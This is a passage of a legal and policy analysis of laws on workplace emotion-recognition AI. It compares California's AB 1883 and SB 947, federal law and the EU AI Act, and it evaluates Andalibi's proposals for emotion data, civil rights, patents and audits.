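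Other rules cover part of this gap. AI that employers use to monitor workers can be high-risk whether or not it infers emotions, although the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 either. Data protection law already applies, and the AI Act lets member states pass laws that protect workers more strongly. The Court of Justice could also reject the Commission's interpretation, because the wording of Article 5(1)(f) covers any AI system that infers emotions at work. Unless it does, an employer in the EU can reasonably treat software that infers emotions only from the words in staff messages as outside the ban.

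## What is missing from US law, and what would Andalibi's proposals change?

No federal law deals specifically with emotion AI at work. California will restrict it from January 1, 2027, under AB 1883, which covers written messages as well as faces and voices but probably leaves out job applicants. Andalibi's proposals would protect more people in more settings. The proposals on sensitive data and civil rights could do a lot if legislators settled hard questions about scope. The patent proposal wouldn't keep any product off the market, and audits would keep products off the market only if an agency had the power to block sales.

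### What can workers rely on now?

Suppose an employer outside California scores a call center agent's voice for anger. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act would help her if the scores led to discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. She could challenge software that marked down Black agents more often, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, but she would need evidence of the pattern, and usually only the employer and the vendor have the data. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases of unintentional discrimination low priority, which leaves more of them to workers' own lawyers.

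Title VII does not protect people whom the software misreads for reasons unrelated to a protected trait. Kempe (2024), in *The Price of Emotion*, imagines a candidate who loses his dream job because an AI recruiter misinterprets his quiet demeanor. He would probably have no discrimination claim unless his quietness was related to, for example, his national origin or a disability.

The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations and questions about disability. Software might count as a medical examination if it claims to detect depression, but almost certainly not if it claims to detect boredom. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 comes closest to a ban, since it stops most private employers from using lie detectors, including voice stress analyzers, on workers and applicants. But it covers only judgments about honesty, so it doesn't stop an employer from analyzing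 a worker's voice for cheerfulness.

Some states go further. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before they collect voiceprints or scans of face geometry, and lets people sue. That law doesn't cover text, and a vendor could also argue that measuring someone's tone doesn't create a voiceprint. Illinois also limits AI-analyzed video interviews and Maryland restricts facial recognition, according to HRKatha, a human resources news site. Both states let employers use these tools if the applicant agrees, which doesn't do much to protect someone who needs the job.

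California's general privacy law gives employees of larger businesses the right to see and delete their data and to limit the use of sensitive information. It doesn't cover public employers or small companies, as the campaign group Oakland Privacy pointed out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026).

None of these laws makes it illegal for an employer to infer what a worker feels. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center goes a little too far, though, when she says that "there are literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

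### What does AB 1883 prohibit?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 and three other workplace AI laws on September 30, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity.

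The law defines a surveillance tool as almost anything that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behavior, other than a person watching. Because the definition includes communications, an employer can't avoid the ban by analyzing written messages instead of voices. AB 1883 therefore closes the gap that Andalibi warned about in 2022, at least for employees. There is no good evidence that Andalibi influenced it. The committee's analysis discusses MetLife's call centers but doesn't cite Andalibi's work.

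AB 1883 applies to private and public employers of any size, and to labor contractors and the companies that hire through them. It protects anyone whom an employer engages or permits to work. That doesn't seem to include job applicants, and the bill's history makes it harder to argue that it does. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) show that legislators deleted control over "access to work or job opportunities" from the definition of an employer. They also removed independent contractors, as business groups had asked.

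Another amendment, which the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883* traces to the Senate Appropriations Committee, removed workers' explicit right to sue. The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce the law instead. Workers might still be able to sue, because California's Private Attorneys General Act generally lets employees sue for penalties under the Labor Code, and AB 1883 still mentions penalties that an employee recovers. A court may have to decide whether they can.

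The penalty is up to $500 per violation. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) notes that this could add up if each employee, use or incident counts separately. For a call center with 200 agents, the maximum would be $500 if the whole program counted as one violation, $100,000 if each employee counted separately, and $4 million a day if each agent took 40 calls a day and every scored call counted. The text doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is hard to know how much the law will deter large employers, although courts can also order them to stop and award punitive damages.

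The exemption for aerospace and defense covers the development of aircraft, and of products or services for national security, military, space or defense purposes. It applies only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract, so a defense company couldn't use the exemption to score its receptionists' moods.

Safety could be a much bigger loophole. AB 1883 allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if" they don't do anything the bill forbids. Barnes & Thornburg reads that condition as covering safety tools too, which would mean the safety clause permits nothing extra. But the April version said that a safety tool must not use AI to infer emotions, and legislators later deleted those words. This suggests they wanted to allow at least some safety tools that use AI to infer emotions.

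The committee's analysis describes SmartCap, a product that reads brain waves to warn miners and other workers when they are tired. California employers couldn't use it under the law firm's reading of the clause, but under the other reading they could, and they could also infer emotions for "safety". AB 1883 doesn't define that term, and unlike the European Commission's guidelines, it doesn't exclude preventing theft or judging performance.

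SB 947, which Newsom signed the same day, covers some of what AB 1883 misses. From July 1, 2027, employers can't discipline or fire someone solely on the basis of an automated system, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If they rely mainly on the system, a person has to corroborate the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of the data behind it. The law also forbids using such systems to infer an employee's protected status, which in California includes mental disability. This would give an employee a second objection to software that labeled them depressed. Like AB 1883, SB 947 doesn't cover hiring.

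### What might Congress do?

The federal bill closest to the subject, the MIND Act, would only order a study. Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced it in September 2025. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), the Federal Trade Commission would spend up to a year examining neural data and "other related data", which includes voice analysis and facial expression recognition that can reveal emotional states. The agency would have to consider hiring, surveillance and performance evaluation, and recommend which uses to prohibit even when people consent.

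That would be a useful start on what Andalibi wants, but the bill's only binding rules cover federal agencies' own use of neurotechnology, so private employers would not have to stop anything. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

Congress could also override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but a later law with similar wording could stop California from enforcing AB 1883. A federal bill based on Andalibi's proposals would therefore need to let states set stricter rules, because a weak national rule that overrode AB 1883 would leave California's employees worse off.

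### Should the law treat emotion data as sensitive?

In Interactions, Andalibi proposes that US law treat emotion data, stated or inferred, as sensitive, even when it doesn't identify anyone. Congress would have to pass a general privacy law, which the US lacks, or states would have to add emotion data to their lists of sensitive information. Including unidentifiable data would be a bigger change, since privacy laws normally cover only information that can be linked to a person or household.

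A good reason to want that change is that an employer could use predictions about a group, such as all the workers in a warehouse, against them without knowing how any one person felt. The California Federation of Labor Unions told the Assembly committee that Perceptyx, a company that analyzes employee surveys, claimed it could create a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to unionize.

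Nearly everything people write expresses some feeling, so a rule about holding emotion data would cover every company's email server and every customer complaint. And if the data doesn't identify anyone, nobody can ask to see it or have it deleted. Legislators could avoid most of these problems by restricting the inference of emotions, and the use of the results against a person or group, instead of the possession of data that might reveal emotions.

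Classifying data as sensitive also tends to give people only a right to consent or opt out. Andalibi writes in the same article that it is "still unclear" how people could meaningfully consent to emotion AI, so this proposal would achieve little in the workplace unless the law also banned some uses.

### Should emotional privacy be a civil right?

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argues that intimate privacy, or privacy about our identities, bodies, health and relationships, should be a civil right. Andalibi wants that right to cover emotions too. Congress or a state legislature would have to create the right by statute, specify whom it binds and give people a way to enforce it.

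A civil right to emotional privacy could solve the consent problem. Employers generally can't make workers sign away their protection against racial discrimination as a condition of being hired, and this right could work the same way. It could also cover patients, students and applicants without a separate law for each.

A right against emotion inference shouldn't cover the everyday inferences people make about each other's feelings, so a statute would have to say which inferences violate the right, by whom and for what purpose. That would make it a lot like a list of specific bans. Vendors might also bring a free speech challenge, since the Supreme Court has treated some restrictions on using data as restrictions on speech.

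California's experience suggests that a broad right isn't enough. Its constitution already lists privacy among people's inalienable rights, yet Isaac Bryan, who wrote AB 1883, argued that current laws "fail to protect workers" from invasive surveillance. The civil right Andalibi proposes would be more useful as a basis for specific prohibitions than as a replacement for them.

### Would patent rules and audits help?

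The US Patent and Trademark Office asks whether an invention is new, nonobvious and useful. Andalibi wants it to expand the usefulness test, for example by requiring applicants to show how they evaluated the technology, in which populations and with what results. Congress would probably have to amend the Patent Act, because applicants now need only a credible use and rarely have to supply test results.

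Refusing a patent doesn't stop anyone from using a technology. A patent lets its owner exclude others, so without one any company could copy the invention, and emotion AI might spread faster. Some companies would also keep their plans secret instead of applying. That would hurt Andalibi's research, which has drawn a lot from published patent applications. The valuable part of the proposal is the public record of who tested what on whom, and legislators could get that more directly by requiring sellers to publish it.

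Andalibi also wants audits before deployment, following the Food and Drug Administration's approach, and suggests that the patent office regulate them. The patent office is an odd choice because it has no say over what companies sell, and many products don't depend on a patent. Congress would have to create the power to block a product, and giving that power to an agency that already regulates products or business practices would make more sense.

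The FDA model is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on the maker, who has to show that a new drug is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. Many emotion AI products might fail that test. But the FDA clears most of the medical devices it reviews because they resemble one already on the market. If an emotion AI regulator copied this shortcut, clearing one weak product could lead it to clear many others like it.

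Deciding what counts as passing an audit is harder, because auditors can't easily check whether software detected anger when scientists disagree about how to establish that someone was angry. Andalibi also objects to accurate software, and passing an audit wouldn't resolve that objection. Audits therefore make more sense for monitoring patients, where an accurate reading might help the person, than for scoring employees.

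### Is a ban on detecting emotions workable?

Forbes columnist Lance Eliot argued against a prohibition in his May 2026 column, *Lawmakers Aiming To Prohibit AI From Detecting Human Emotions Or Mental States*. He thinks it would be impractical and could hinder useful applications such as mental health support, according to PulseAugur's summary, *Lawmakers target AI emotion detection, but experts warn of impracticality*.

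This is a strong objection to a general ban. A chatbot has to detect despair in some way to respond sensibly to "I can't face tomorrow", and building one that couldn't would be dangerous. It is also hard to see how a developer could remove a language model's ability to detect emotion without damaging its ability to understand language.

The objection is much weaker against a ban on what employers do. An earlier version of AB 1883 prohibited tools "capable of" recognizing emotions, which might have outlawed most general-purpose chatbots at work. The final law prohibits using a tool for that purpose. An investigator can look for purchases, settings, dashboards and scores in personnel files without having to determine what a model can do. Since 1988, the lie detector law has similarly restricted most private employers while leaving government agencies free to use the same machines.

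Business groups also called AB 1883 unworkable, but many of their examples concerned parts that legislators later removed, such as the limits on facial recognition. Some of the remaining examples are fair. The groups wanted to keep tools that detect shouting or calls for help, and tools that flag inappropriate behavior toward customers. Detecting shouting or calls for help might qualify as safety, and software that only measures loudness may not infer an emotion at all. Flagging inappropriate behavior is a harder case, because "inappropriate" could easily include sounding annoyed.

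A ban would also be hard to enforce. Workers know when they are taking a polygraph test, but they may not know when a manager pastes their messages into a chatbot and asks whether they seem unhappy. AB 1883 appears to forbid this, but it doesn't require employers to tell workers what software they use, so few such violations would be discovered. Requiring disclosure would help. The law could also make it harder for workers to get support, since an employer that offers staff a counseling chatbot might break the law if the chatbot infers distress.

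### The four cases in the United States

The table shows how AB 1883 and Andalibi's proposals would apply to the four uses in the EU comparison. It assumes the US would at least match the EU's ban, as Andalibi asks.

| Use | AB 1883, from January 2027 | Andalibi's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a call center agent's voice for anger | Illegal, unless the safety clause applies | Illegal |
| Inferring emotions from the wording of employees' messages | Illegal, unless the safety clause applies | Sensitive data at least; illegal if the ban covered emotion data from any source |
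| Rating a job applicant's face and voice in a video interview | Probably legal | Illegal |
| Monitoring a patient's emotions | Legal | Sensitive data and an audit first; possibly a ban |

In call centers, the ban's reach will depend largely on what counts as an "emotional state". As in Europe, software like MetLife's that detects tiredness might fall outside it. But a court might apply AB 1883 to tools that analyze the caller, such as the empathy prompts that the EU's ban allows, because it refers to "an individual's" emotional state, not an employee's.

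California restricts emotion recognition from messages more strictly than the EU does, but is less strict about its use on job applicants. Because AB 1883 doesn't cover applicants, a company there could reject someone based on how software rated their expression, but couldn't use the same software on the person it hired. Extending the bill to applicants would be the simplest way to bring it closer to what Andalibi wants.

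AB 1883 changes nothing for patients. Federal health privacy rules limit how hospitals share information about a patient's mood, but they don't stop hospitals from inferring that mood. Merchant reports that Newsom also signed a law requiring that licensed health care workers, not AI, continue to make the decisions in clinical settings. This law only partly addresses Andalibi's concern about patients losing influence over their care, because clinicians can still defer to the software.
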